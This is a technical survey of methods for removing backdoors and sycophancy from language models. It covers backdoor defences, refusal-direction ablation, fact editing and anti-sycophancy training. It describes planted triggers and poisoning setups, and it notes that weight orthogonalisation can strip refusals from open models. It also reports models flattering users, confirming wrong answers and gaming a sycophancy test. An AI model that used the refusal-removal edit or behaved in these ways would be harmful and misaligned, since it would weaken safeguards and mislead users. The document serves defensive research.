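The first term keeps the model predicting clean text. The second trains later layers not to amplify a small disturbance, because the researchers think a trigger takes effect through this amplification. Training takes less than four minutes on one GPU.

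CROW reduced the average attack success rate from 33% to 0.5% for sentiment backdoors in Llama-2-7B and from 90% to 7% for refusal backdoors in Llama-2-13B. Plain fine-tuning on the same 100 examples CROW used left the success rate of the refusal backdoors at 63%. One backdoor with a composite trigger still worked 25% of the time after CROW.

Min and colleagues say that CROW preserves the model's usefulness, but their plain fine-tuning control preserved more. On MT-Bench, a set of general questions marked out of 10, Llama-2-7B models with sentiment backdoors averaged 2.51 before repair, 3.77 after CROW and 5.27 after plain fine-tuning on the same examples. The constraint therefore kept the models from regaining about another 1.5 points, although the gap was much smaller for refusal backdoors. Doubling α from 5.5 to 11 also lowered a code model's score from 3.95 to 3.23.

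CROW may also be unsuitable for harms without a trigger. If a model agrees with every user, no particular input sets off the behaviour, so there may be no abrupt jump for CROW to smooth.

### How the backdoor defences compare

The tests of BEEAR and CROW measure general helpfulness, not a skill that the poisoned examples taught. The same is true of the broadest comparison of these defences, by Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*. They planted backdoors that produced hate speech or misinformation in three models. They measured clean accuracy on trivia questions. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, here short children's stories, so lower is better. These are the results for Mistral-7B:

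| Method | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.3% | 5.7 |
| Fine-Mixing | 27.8% | 80.6% | 16.1 |
| Model merging | 20.2% | 99.0% | 15.1 |
| BEEAR | 30.5% | 91.0% | 10.6 |
| BackFlush, gradient ascent | 1.4% | 99.7% | 10.5 |
| BackFlush, rotation | 1.0% | 98.6% | 6.4 |

Merging did little harm to clean accuracy but nearly tripled perplexity, which suggests damage that the trivia questions did not measure. Fine-Mixing left this model with low clean accuracy, but in Llama-3-8B accuracy fell only from 95.5% to 93.1%. BEEAR did far worse here than in its own paper, which Rachapudi and colleagues attribute to the fact that the method requires anticipating the harmful output.

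BackFlush teaches the model unrelated material, in this case science questions, then makes it unlearn that material, and the original backdoor disappears too. The first version unlearns by gradient ascent. The second rotates the model's internal representation of the science questions until it points the opposite way, which disturbs the rest of the model less. Rachapudi and colleagues observed this effect, but their experiments do not establish why removing one association should remove another.

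They also checked whether each model kept its watermark, a harmless trigger and response that prove who owns it. Because a watermark works much like a backdoor, this is a small test of whether a repair can remove one and keep the other. The rotation version and BEEAR preserved the watermark, while merging, Fine-Mixing and gradient ascent destroyed it. The high clean accuracy is weaker evidence of a retained skill, because BackFlush trains on trivia questions throughout the repair and may be teaching the model the answers again.

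In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker control of the whole training process. They made Llama-2-7B-Chat biased for or against abortion, OpenAI and Joe Biden, using data in which 5% to 100% of the examples were poisoned. They measured utility with MMLU, on which the original model scored 0.46 and random guessing would score 0.25.

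CROW did much more damage here, reducing average MMLU scores to between 0.37 and 0.41 for backdoors triggered by particular words. For two attacks that used a topic as the trigger and trained the model on answers derived from its own, the average fell to about 0.32 in one and to between 0.23 and 0.31 in the other. In a third topic-based attack, with biased answers written by GPT-4, CROW barely reduced the negative bias but still lowered MMLU to between 0.33 and 0.40.

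Das and colleagues conjecture that training on the model's own answers strengthened its useful behaviour and the backdoor in the same weights, so removing the backdoor also damaged the useful behaviour. The evidence for this is weak. Before any defence, the models from the two most damaging attacks scored below the original on MMLU, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training strengthened useful behaviour.

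A more direct test also gave mixed results. The researchers changed each poisoned answer to a normal answer followed by a biased passage, so that a single example taught both. After CROW, this change lowered the average MMLU score from 0.40 to 0.33 for the negative GPT-4 attack, but made no difference for one attack built on the model's own answers. Removing a harm may well reduce the model's abilities more when the harm was trained together with a skill, but these experiments do not establish that it generally does.

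Das and colleagues also tested CleanGen, which does not change the weights. As the suspect model writes, CleanGen compares the model's token probabilities with those of a clean reference model and replaces any token to which the suspect model gives a far higher probability. This removed most of the bias and kept MMLU at about 0.46, but it requires running two models at once. MMLU also does not measure whether a newly taught skill survives. If the reference model would have answered a question about paragliding in English, CleanGen might replace the suspect model's French words along with its bad advice.

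## Removing directions and editing associations inside the model

Pruning, merging and constrained fine-tuning change many weights at once. Narrower edits delete one direction from the model's activations or change its answer to one question. They remove the harm and keep the skill only if they target the harm itself and the skill doesn't depend on what they change.

### Estimating a direction

The usual estimate is a difference of means. The developer collects one group of texts that shows the behaviour and another that does not, runs both through the model, and subtracts the average activations at some layer:

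r = average activation with the behaviour − average activation without it

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this method to find a direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They compared 128 harmful instructions with 128 harmless ones, which gave a candidate direction for each combination of layer and token in the fixed text that follows the instruction. They used a smaller set of prompts to pick the candidate that affected refusals most and other behaviour least.

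A stable estimate needs few examples. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), random subsets of 32 prompts per group gave directions with an average cosine of 0.96 to the full estimate. But a stable estimate can still mix refusal with subject matter, because harmful and harmless prompts differ in both. When both groups consisted of harmless prompts, some refused and some answered, the direction had a cosine of only about 0.10 with the usual one. The usual "refusal direction" therefore seems to depend heavily on the harmfulness of the request. Using clean twins would avoid much of this mixing.

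### Steering, ablation and permanent edits

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes:

x′ = x + αr

A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to a Gemma model and asked it about the health benefits of yoga, the model refused to answer on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

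Steering moves every activation by the same amount, whether or not the behaviour was present, so it can overshoot. Ablation, the deletion described earlier, removes only the part of each activation that lies along the direction. Arditi and colleagues applied it at every layer and every token. (Other researchers ablate a direction during fine-tuning, to stop the model from learning the harm.)

Both interventions run alongside the model, so anyone who runs the weights without them gets the original behaviour back. Weight orthogonalisation makes ablation permanent. A layer's activations are a running total of what the embeddings, the attention blocks and the MLPs (the feed-forward part of each layer) have added so far. If none of them adds anything along r̂, the direction scaled to length 1, the total never has a component there. The edit therefore changes every matrix W that writes to this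 total:

W′ = W − r̂(r̂ᵀW)

Removing a direction from the model's weights is mathematically equivalent to ablating it at run time. Arditi and colleagues used this edit to stop open models from refusing requests, without further training or examples of harmful answers. A developer could remove a harmful behaviour the same way, but would lose part of any good behaviour whose direction overlaps with the harmful one.

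### NEEDLE's protected edit

The method in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (October 2026) is designed to avoid that loss for one good behaviour, refusing harmful requests. It needs two estimates at each layer.

The first is the backdoor direction b. The defender takes 100 ordinary prompts, makes a triggered version of each, and subtracts the average activation over the ordinary answers from the average over the triggered ones. The defender then removes any part of this difference that lies along the ordinary average and scales the rest to length 1.

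The second is a refusal subspace R, four perpendicular directions that the defender estimates from 100 pairs of refused and answered harmful requests. The first is the difference of means, and the other three capture the main ways individual pairs depart from it. In the Gemma model, ablating the first direction cut refusals on a set of harmful requests from 95% to 48%, and ablating all four cut them to 18%. Random changes of the same size as the four-direction ablation left refusals at 56% to 81%.

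NEEDLE then computes the part of b that lies outside the refusal subspace, and edits the weights with it:

u = (I − RRᵀ)b

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

The term bᵀW measures how much W writes along b. Plain orthogonalisation subtracts that amount along b itself, while NEEDLE subtracts a rescaled amount along u. Because u is the projection of b away from R, bᵀu = ‖u‖² and Rᵀu = 0. It follows that

bᵀW′ = bᵀW − (bᵀu)(bᵀW) / ‖u‖² = bᵀW − bᵀW = 0

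RᵀW′ = RᵀW − (Rᵀu)(bᵀW) / ‖u‖² = RᵀW

The edited matrix writes nothing along the backdoor direction and exactly as much as before along the refusal directions.

Suppose refusal is a single direction, (1, 0), and b = (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is again 0.6. Then u = (0, 0.8) and ‖u‖² = 0.64. The table shows what happens to an output consisting only of refusal.

| Edit | Amount subtracted | New output | Part along b | Part along refusal |
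|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 1 |
| Plain ablation | 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) | (0.64, −0.48) | 0 | 0.64 |
| Protected edit | (0.6 / 0.64) × (0, 0.8) | (1, −0.75) | 0 | 1 |

This may seem to contradict the earlier calculation, in which deleting a harm direction always cost some of an overlapping skill. That limit applies to methods that subtract along the direction they measure. NEEDLE measures along b and subtracts along u, and pays with a larger change: the output moves by 0.75 instead of 0.6. If c is the cosine between b and the refusal subspace, the protected edit is larger than the plain one by a factor of

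1 / √(1 − c²)

This is 1.25 when c = 0.6, about 2.3 when c = 0.9 and about 7.1 when c = 0.99, and it grows without bound as the directions approach each other. At c = 1, u is zero and no edit can satisfy both conditions. The larger change can also affect other behavior. In the example, it adds −0.75 to the output on an axis where the output was zero, and if the model uses that axis for something else, the edit disturbs that too.

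The edit also preserves any refusal the backdoor produces. If the trigger makes the model write b = (0.6, 0.8), the edited output is (0.6, −0.45), which has no component along b but keeps the full refusal component of 0.6. Some of the harm therefore survives if the backdoor causes refusals, though this matters little if it causes insults.

An overlap of 0.6 is realistic. A backdoor that insults the user had an average cosine of 0.59 with the refusal subspace across the edited layers of a Qwen model, and 0.40 in Gemma. A backdoor that refuses ordinary requests averaged 0.86 in Qwen and 0.62 in Gemma.

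### Correcting the drift between layers

The two equations are exact for each matrix but not for the model as a whole. Once layer 12 has changed, layer 13 receives different inputs, and its refusal components drift. NEEDLE therefore edits layers 12 to 34 in order and corrects each before moving on:

1. It runs the same texts through the backdoored model and the partly edited one, and records the difference d in the four refusal coordinates.
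2. It fits a linear map C that predicts d from the activations inside the layer's MLP. The fit is a ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients.
3. It adds VC to the MLP's output matrix, where V = R − u(bᵀR) / ‖u‖².

The formula for V has the same form as the main edit, so bᵀV = 0 and RᵀV = I. The correction can therefore restore the refusal coordinates without adding any component along b. In the two-dimensional example, V is (1, −0.75).

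### How well NEEDLE worked

The researchers planted six backdoors each in Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The triggered behaviour was an insult, a refusal or a secret key in the model's code, and the trigger was either the word "BadMagic" or an opening line that gave the year. The table gives averages over the six backdoors, first for Gemma and then for Qwen. Capability is the relative loss on five general benchmarks, so a negative number is an improvement. The last column gives the KL divergence, which measures how far the next-token probabilities moved on ordinary prompts (0 means no change).

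| Method | Attack success rate | Capability lost | Change in harmful answers, points | Output shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% / 99.1% | – | – | – |
| NEEDLE | 1.7% / 5.0% | 0.5% / 0.7% | +4.0 / −3.7 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | 69.3% / 65.4% | −0.8% / −2.0% | +1.4 / −2.4 | 0.54 / 0.57 |
| Same, with the trigger in each prompt | 29.4% / 29.6% | −0.7% / −1.9% | +6.0 / +3.4 | 0.50 / 0.55 |
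| CROW | 5.0% / 63.3% | 14.8% / 4.5% | +19.8 / +3.6 | 0.64 / 0.38 |
| BD-VAX | 37.6% / 27.8% | −1.6% / −3.9% | +6.5 / +1.4 | 0.73 / 0.69 |

CROW trains the model to keep its activations smooth from layer to layer. BD-VAX trains several backdoored copies of the model, uses them to find suspicious components, suppresses those components, and then fine-tunes.

The most important comparison is with fine-tuning on triggered prompts paired with good answers, because that also requires knowing the trigger. Fine-tuning cut the success rates of all the insult and refusal backdoors to 1% or below, whereas NEEDLE left Qwen's two refusal backdoors at 11.5% and 15.5%. Fine-tuning's poor average comes entirely from the code backdoors, which still worked 84% to 92% of the time. The training data may partly explain this, because the 100 examples were general instructions from Alpaca, while the code backdoor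 responds only to coding requests. NEEDLE's estimate of b, by contrast, used triggered coding prompts.

NEEDLE has a clearer advantage in preserving the model's other behavior. For one refusal backdoor in Gemma, harmful answers rose from 4.4% to 8.7% after NEEDLE and to 23.2% after fine-tuning with the trigger. The protection is still incomplete, since NEEDLE raised harmful answers from 6.8% to 15.9% for Gemma's other refusal backdoor. The apparent improvement in Qwen's safety comes from a single backdoor, where harmful answers fell by 28.5 points. Over the other five, they rose by 1.2 points on average.

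Some parts of the method helped more than others in the edit of one insult backdoor in Gemma. Plain orthogonalisation raised harmful answers by 14.0 points. Protecting one refusal direction reduced the rise to 11.6 points, protecting all four reduced it to 6.7, and adding the layer-by-layer correction reduced it to 5.8. Removal of the backdoor depended much more on how b was estimated. Plain removal left an attack success rate of 5.5% when b came from all the answer's tokens, but 100% when it came from the prompt's last token.

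The code backdoor comes closest to a poisoned example that also teaches a skill, because the poisoned answers were ordinary programs with one harmful line. After NEEDLE, the key never appeared, and scores on two programming tests changed by between −2.4 and +6.7 points. But both models could already program, so this does not show that a newly learned skill would survive. The algebra would allow a developer to protect such a skill by adding to R the directions for, say, answering in French, but the researchers tested only refusal.

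NEEDLE also assumes that the defender knows the trigger and how the attacker inserts it, because computing b requires triggered answers. A company that knows the trigger could simply block it in its own product, so a permanent edit is more useful for a model that other people will download and run. All the backdoors were artificial and had an explicit trigger, and the researchers did not test whether further fine-tuning would bring them back.

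### The side effects of steering

NEEDLE protects one chosen behaviour and measures the rest afterwards. Raj instead accounted for general capability when choosing the steering strength. For each of the seven behaviours and four models described earlier, he chose the strength with the largest effect that kept accuracy loss on three multiple-choice benchmarks within a set limit. He then tested that strength, unchanged, on new questions.

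With a limit of one percentage point, 32 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction had no usable setting. Of the other 24, nine still had their effect and stayed within the limit on the new questions. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 did both. Some of the failures at the one-point limit may be due to noise, because Raj required the pessimistic end of a confidence interval to stay within the limit.

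Performance fell more outside the protected benchmarks. At the three-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that require written solutions, fell by 10.2 points on average. Raj used only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases, so the average is more reliable than any individual result. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by 6.6%.

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) found that steering changed reasoning scores by less than 2%. This is compatible with Raj's maths loss, which appeared only when the model had to write out a solution. The main reasoning tests in *SteeringSafety* were multiple-choice, like Raj's protected benchmarks, so they may also have missed damage to written answers. The paper's standard setting also rejected any intervention that moved the output too far on ordinary prompts.

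Most of the damage Siu and colleagues found was to other aspects of behaviour. They used five methods to steer three models to reduce refusal, hallucination or bias, and measured what else changed. Social behaviours such as sycophancy and needlessly prolonging a conversation worsened most, by up to 76%. Steering against hallucination moved one model's stated political views to the left and another's to the right. Steering only on prompts that resembled the target usually reduced these side effects but didn't eliminate them.

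Wollschläger and colleagues found that perpendicular directions can still interfere with each other, and *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) cites a similar result by Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim. NEEDLE's protection of refusal is also geometric, so it may have the same problem, which would be consistent with the remaining rise in harmful answers.

COAST, the method in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026), uses statistics of the model's ordinary activations to estimate how disruptive a change in each direction would be. It then chooses the least disruptive change that still achieves a set amount of steering. NEEDLE instead makes the smallest edit that meets its two conditions, which treats changes in all directions as equally disruptive.

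### Changing a single fact

Another group of methods edits one association at a time. It developed as a way to correct outdated facts without retraining, and it relies on a simple picture of where a model stores them. The second matrix W in an MLP acts as a lookup table. Its input, the key k, encodes something like "the Eiffel Tower is located in", and its output, the value v, encodes "Paris":

Wk = v

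The editor first finds the layers that matter most for recalling the fact, then changes W so that the key returns a new value. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give a simplified form of the update in ROME, the first of these methods. For a new value v₁ and key k₁,

Δ = (v₁ − Wk₁)k₁ᵀ / (k₁ᵀk₁)

Multiplying W + Δ by k₁ gives v₁ exactly. For any other key k₀, the edit changes the output by (k₁ᵀk₀) / (k₁ᵀk₁) times the change at k₁, so the damage depends on how much the keys overlap. If k₁ = (1, 0) and k₀ = (0.6, 0.8), the output for the second fact changes by 60% of the change meant only for the first.

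MEMIT edits many facts at once and takes the others into account. Let K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and values of the new facts, and K₀ the keys of facts to preserve. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, write its update for a single batch as

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

This minimises the combined error on new and preserved facts, so a large enough batch of edits can still outweigh the preserved facts. Nobody has a full list of what a model knows, so in practice K₀ comes from about 100,000 facts in Wikipedia.

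AlphaEdit, the method of Fang and colleagues, forbids the trade-off. It computes a matrix P that projects onto the null space of K₀, the input directions that the preserved keys do not use, and allows only updates of the form ΔP. Since PK₀ = 0,

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

In the two-key example, projecting k₁ away from k₀ gives (0.64, −0.48). Rescaling this so that the first fact still receives its full change gives (1, −0.75), which replaces k₁ᵀ in ROME's formula. Its product with k₀ is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the second fact doesn't change. The numbers match those in NEEDLE's edit because AlphaEdit uses the same calculation to protect certain inputs to a matrix that NEEDLE uses to protect certain outputs. The edit is again 1.25 times as large and becomes impossible if the two keys coincide.

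Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B, in batches, using CounterFact, a dataset that replaces true statements with false ones.

| Method | New fact preferred | Related facts intact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit performs by far the best here, although MEMIT inserted 98.6% of the new facts into an older model, GPT-J. AlphaEdit guarantees that existing knowledge is preserved, but performance on related facts still dropped by more than 20 points. The guarantee covers only the keys in the sample, and only approximately, because the method treats very small overlaps as zero.

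### What happens as edits accumulate

Suresh and Hariharan reproduced these results for AlphaEdit, then continued to 10,000 edits. The table shows how often each model ranked the new fact above the old one. A model that ranked them at random would do so half the time.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
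| GPT2-XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

All four models were near chance at 5,000 edits, possibly because the edits use up the room in the null space. The recovery in GPT-J is still unexplained, and Suresh and Hariharan acknowledge that it may be an artefact of the evaluation.

General ability declined as well, most severely in the strongest model. By 10,000 edits, Llama3-8B's score on MMLU had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1, and its score on a reading test from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Its ability to refuse dangerous requests while answering harmless ones that sound dangerous also dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits, even though none of the edits concerned safety.

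The edited models also often wrote incoherent text after 2,000 edits, even though their preferences between single words matched the published results. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the editing or a bug in the published code caused this. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, perhaps because their layers are built differently. Gemma-2 rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the running total, which breaks the assumption that a change to W has a proportional effect. NEEDLE's correction adjusts for this step in Gemma 3.

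Repairing a handful of false facts would rarely take thousands of edits. But the French dataset has 5,000 rows, each with its own piece of bad advice, so correcting them one by one would bring a model to the point where AlphaEdit stopped working in these tests. The model would also remain reckless about anything the rows do not mention.

### Replacing the parts that carry a backdoor

A backdoor is also an association, between a trigger and a response, so editing might suit it better. Lamparth and Reuel tried this on GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned the model on book passages, 3% of which contained a three-word trigger followed by toxic text.

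They replaced the output of one module at a time with its average to find the parts responsible. The MLPs in the early layers mattered most. Replacing any one of several MLPs between layers 2 and 6 cut the average toxicity of triggered outputs from 0.29 to between 0.13 and 0.19, while replacing an attention block in those layers left it at 0.25 or above. Layer 1 also mattered, but the model became incoherent without it.

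They then replaced the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 with much simpler matrices:

A = σ₁a₁a₁ᵀ + σ₂a₂a₂ᵀ

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two directions in which the module's outputs vary most across a set of test inputs, some of them triggered. Lamparth and Reuel could set the toxicity anywhere from 0.19 down to 0.07 by changing the scaling factors σ₁ and σ₂, the only numbers left to adjust. Nobody needs to know the trigger, as long as some of the inputs contain it.

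At the lowest setting, the edit removed about three quarters of the toxic response. The model's loss on validation text rose from 3.25 to 3.34, or roughly 9% more perplexity. That increase is moderate, but the edit discards everything else the two MLPs did, and the researchers did not test particular skills. The backdoor was already weak, and they caution that stronger attacks and larger models may be harder to analyse. Removing two whole modules still left part of the harm, while NEEDLE, when the trigger was known, removed much stronger backdoors and changed far less.

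### Why a fact is an easier target than a disposition

To change a model's stored location for the Eiffel Tower, a developer can use a question about it as the key and the right answer as the value, then check the edit with a few rephrased questions. Recklessness has no such key because it can appear in an answer to almost any prompt, and the right replacement is different each time. The developer has to infer what to edit from examples and hope that they cover the forms recklessness takes.

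A single direction captures some dispositions better than others. Siu and colleagues suggest that refusal is comparatively easy to steer because the boundary between refusing and answering is sharp, while hallucination covers several different failures. Raj's tests with open-ended questions only partly support this. On a scale from 0 to 4, steering against refusal lowered its score only from 2.62 to 2.25, while steering against sycophancy lowered its score from 2.29 to 1.35. Steering toward or against hallucination raised its score slightly, from 1.86 to about 2.08, although the same directions had worked on multiple-choice questions.

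Sometimes the developer cannot collect the examples. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried to extract directions for 53 traits in two models. One model, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write any "evil" answers, so they had none to average and instead used a direction from a fine-tuned version of the model. They also found that strengthening two traits at once could weaken both, so adding up separate interventions may not work for handling several harms.

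A backdoor with a fixed response falls between the two cases. The trigger works like a key and the planted sentence like a value, which probably explains much of NEEDLE's success. A backdoor whose trigger switched on a general disposition, such as giving subtly bad advice, would have a key but no corresponding value.

Facts are also easier to edit without affecting what the developer wants to keep, because different facts mostly have different keys, although this separation fails when the edits become too numerous. A disposition often shares its direction with behaviour the developer wants. For example, a model might learn a single "agree with the user" direction from the maths problems, and ablating it or steering against it would weaken both correct and incorrect confirmations. To confirm only correct answers, the model has to check the arithmetic before it agrees, and neither changing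 the agreement direction nor editing a single fact makes it do that.

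## Sycophancy learned from data that also teaches a skill

Chat models pick up some of their sycophancy from the same ratings that teach them to be helpful. People compare two answers to a prompt and choose the better one. A preference model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the chat model towards answers that the preference model scores highly.

Suppose a user asks for confirmation that the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 is 6. One answer confirms it, and the other says it is 4. A sensible rater picks the first answer, which is both more accurate and more agreeable. The rating records only the choice, not which quality the rater was rewarding. Comparing many ratings can separate the two qualities, but only if some users are wrong.

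### What raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, including truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted the model

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

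Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if the answers have it equally. Each α estimates how much raters favour that feature when the other features stay the same, and σ turns the sum into a probability. Raters favoured truthful answers, but agreement with the user's beliefs was also consistently among the best predictors of their choices. No single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points.

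Sharma and colleagues also tested cases where the user was wrong. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote a persuasive sycophantic answer to each. The preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored these answers above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answers, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

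More recent evidence suggests that the general preference for agreement is weak. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded answers in three preference datasets for how much they agreed with the user, and judged whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one.

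| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, clearly rewarded some unwarranted agreement with users. Community Alignment's annotators, who came from five countries, slightly penalised it. In all three datasets, much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right.

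These correct ratings can still cause sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset contains many valid claims, its ratings may correctly reward agreement and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general. Removing bad ratings would not help, because the ratings that teach this association are accurate.

### Maths problems in which the user is always right

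The maths dataset mentioned throughout this report isolates the same problem. Ariana Azarbal and colleagues created it in 2025, and *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) expanded part of it to 1,000 examples. In one example, a user studying number theory thinks that the greatest common divisor of 192 and 160 is 32 and asks whether this is correct. The answer praises the user's reasoning, works through Euclid's algorithm, confirms the result and ends with more praise.

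Both groups trained Gemma models with about two billion parameters. In the original experiments, the training improved the model's arithmetic, including on remainder problems, which do not appear explicitly in the data. It also made the model confirm wrong answers, even though the dataset contained no example of sycophancy. This effect spread to other maths and, more weakly, to questions about capital cities and medical advice. Its size varied a lot between training runs.

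Wichers and colleagues measured the benign skill by asking for the divisor without proposing an answer, and sycophancy by proposing a wrong one. They mainly tested inoculation, which adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts. Most instructions to treat the user's answer as correct reduced sycophancy and slightly lowered accuracy on the trained task, while accuracy on remainders rose. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

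The only remedy they tested after training was to warn the model in the prompt that the user might be wrong. The best of seven such warnings reduced sycophancy only slightly, so the model had not simply misunderstood what the user wanted.

A different set of training instructions called for praise. The resulting models praised users less but confirmed wrong answers at least as often as before, even though praise and agreement appeared together in every training answer.

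### Less agreement or better judgement

A repaired model should still agree with users who are right. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), which reuses the maths data, therefore has three tests: the user proposes no answer, a correct answer or a wrong answer. The last two can be combined into one measure:

discrimination = agreement when the user is right − agreement when the user is wrong

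Suppose a model agrees with 98% of correct users and 90% of incorrect ones. Its discrimination, the difference between the two rates, is 8 points. One repair lowers the rates to 50% and 42%. This cuts sycophancy by more than half but leaves discrimination at 8 points, so the model has only become more likely to disagree with everyone. Another repair gives rates of 96% and 10%, which raises discrimination to 86 points and shows that the model now checks the user's answer.

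A model can also score well on sycophancy tests by ignoring the question. In one experiment in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026), the model learned to give the same answer to every true-or-false question. Its measured sycophancy fell to zero because it never changed its answer to suit the user, but its accuracy was about 50%.

### Synthetic corrective data

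The maths dataset lacks examples in which the user is wrong, but a developer can easily generate them. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true and false statements, such as a claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They added an invented user who agreed or disagreed with each statement, and trained the model to give the correct answer whatever the user's opinion. Because some of these users are right, the data does not reward disagreement for its own sake.

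They removed every statement that the model misjudged when the prompt included no user opinion. If the model can't distinguish true statements from false ones, the correct answers are effectively random to it and can't teach it to ignore the user's opinion. This step was essential for one 62-billion-parameter model, which behaved erratically when trained on the unfiltered data.

Wei and colleagues applied the training to four versions of Google's Flan-PaLM. On questions about politics and other matters of opinion, the trained models repeated the user's view 4.7 to 10 percentage points less often. Before training, the three larger models tended to agree with obviously wrong sums when the user endorsed them. Afterward, they rejected nearly all of these sums, but the smallest model, with eight billion parameters, began to accept every one. The test contained only wrong sums, so a model that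 rejected everything would have scored perfectly.

In *Euston*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) avoided this weakness by testing a model on 200 true and 200 false mathematical statements. They trained an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model on 3,026 statements from research papers, each paired with a corrupted version, and rewarded it for correctly answering "true" or "false". The training targets a related form of sycophancy, in which a model accepts a false theorem because someone has asked about it. The rates below are calculated from their published scores.

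| Statement | Model's verdict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 21.0% | 48.5% |
| True | False | 38.5% | 51.5% |
| True | None | 40.5% | 0% |
| False | True | 26.5% | 20.5% |
| False | False | 38.0% | 79.0% |
| False | None | 35.5% | 0.5% |

Cheng and colleagues warn that the trained model rejects 51.5% of true statements, up from 38.5% before training. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the model, but the increase overstates the harm done by training. The original model often ran out of space before reaching a verdict, and when it did reach one on a true statement, it was wrong 65% of the time. The trained model is therefore less biased against true statements than the original.

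The trained model's score on AIME 2026, a difficult maths competition, fell from 69.2% to 65.0%, which could be due to chance. Among the attempts that each model finished, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 71.3%. This is partly because the trained model finishes more of the hard problems, but Cheng and colleagues think some of the damage is real. An earlier version, trained on less data, scored 40.0%. Teaching a model to doubt false mathematics can therefore make it worse at mathematics, and the amount of corrective data seems to matter.

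### Pinpoint tuning

Fine-tuning against sycophancy can also damage unrelated abilities. In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to limit this damage with pinpoint tuning, which trains only a few attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. They applied it to models that give a correct answer and then abandon it when the user expresses doubt.

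1. The developer runs the model on a conversation in which the user says, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and on a version in which the user thinks the answer is right.
2. In the first run, the developer replaces the output of one head with its output from the second, and measures how much less likely the model becomes to start its reply with an apology.
3. After repeating this for every head, the developer fine-tunes only those with the largest effect and leaves the rest of the model fixed.

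About 4% of the attention heads had a noticeable effect. Disabling them one after another in Llama-2-13B reduced the share of challenges that produced an apology from 100% to 18%. The training conversations then taught the model to defend correct answers, and apologise for wrong ones and revise them. The table compares pinpoint tuning with training all the weights on the same data.

| Model | Correct answers kept when challenged | School maths | Programming |
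|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, original | 18.9% | 33.9% | 23.2% |
| All weights trained | 84.1% | 25.3% | 18.3% |
| 64 heads trained | 86.7% | 35.5% | 20.7% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 63.6% | 42.6% | 29.3% |
| All weights trained | 78.5% | 32.5% | 20.1% |
| 32 heads trained | 84.7% | 43.8% | 36.0% |

Pinpoint tuning caused much less loss of other skills, but finding the right heads explains only part of its success. Training 64 random heads in Llama-2-13B still got the model to keep 74% of its correct answers. With an ordinary LoRA adapter, the model kept 80% and scored 37.9% on school maths. Much of the benefit may come from limiting how far training can change the model.

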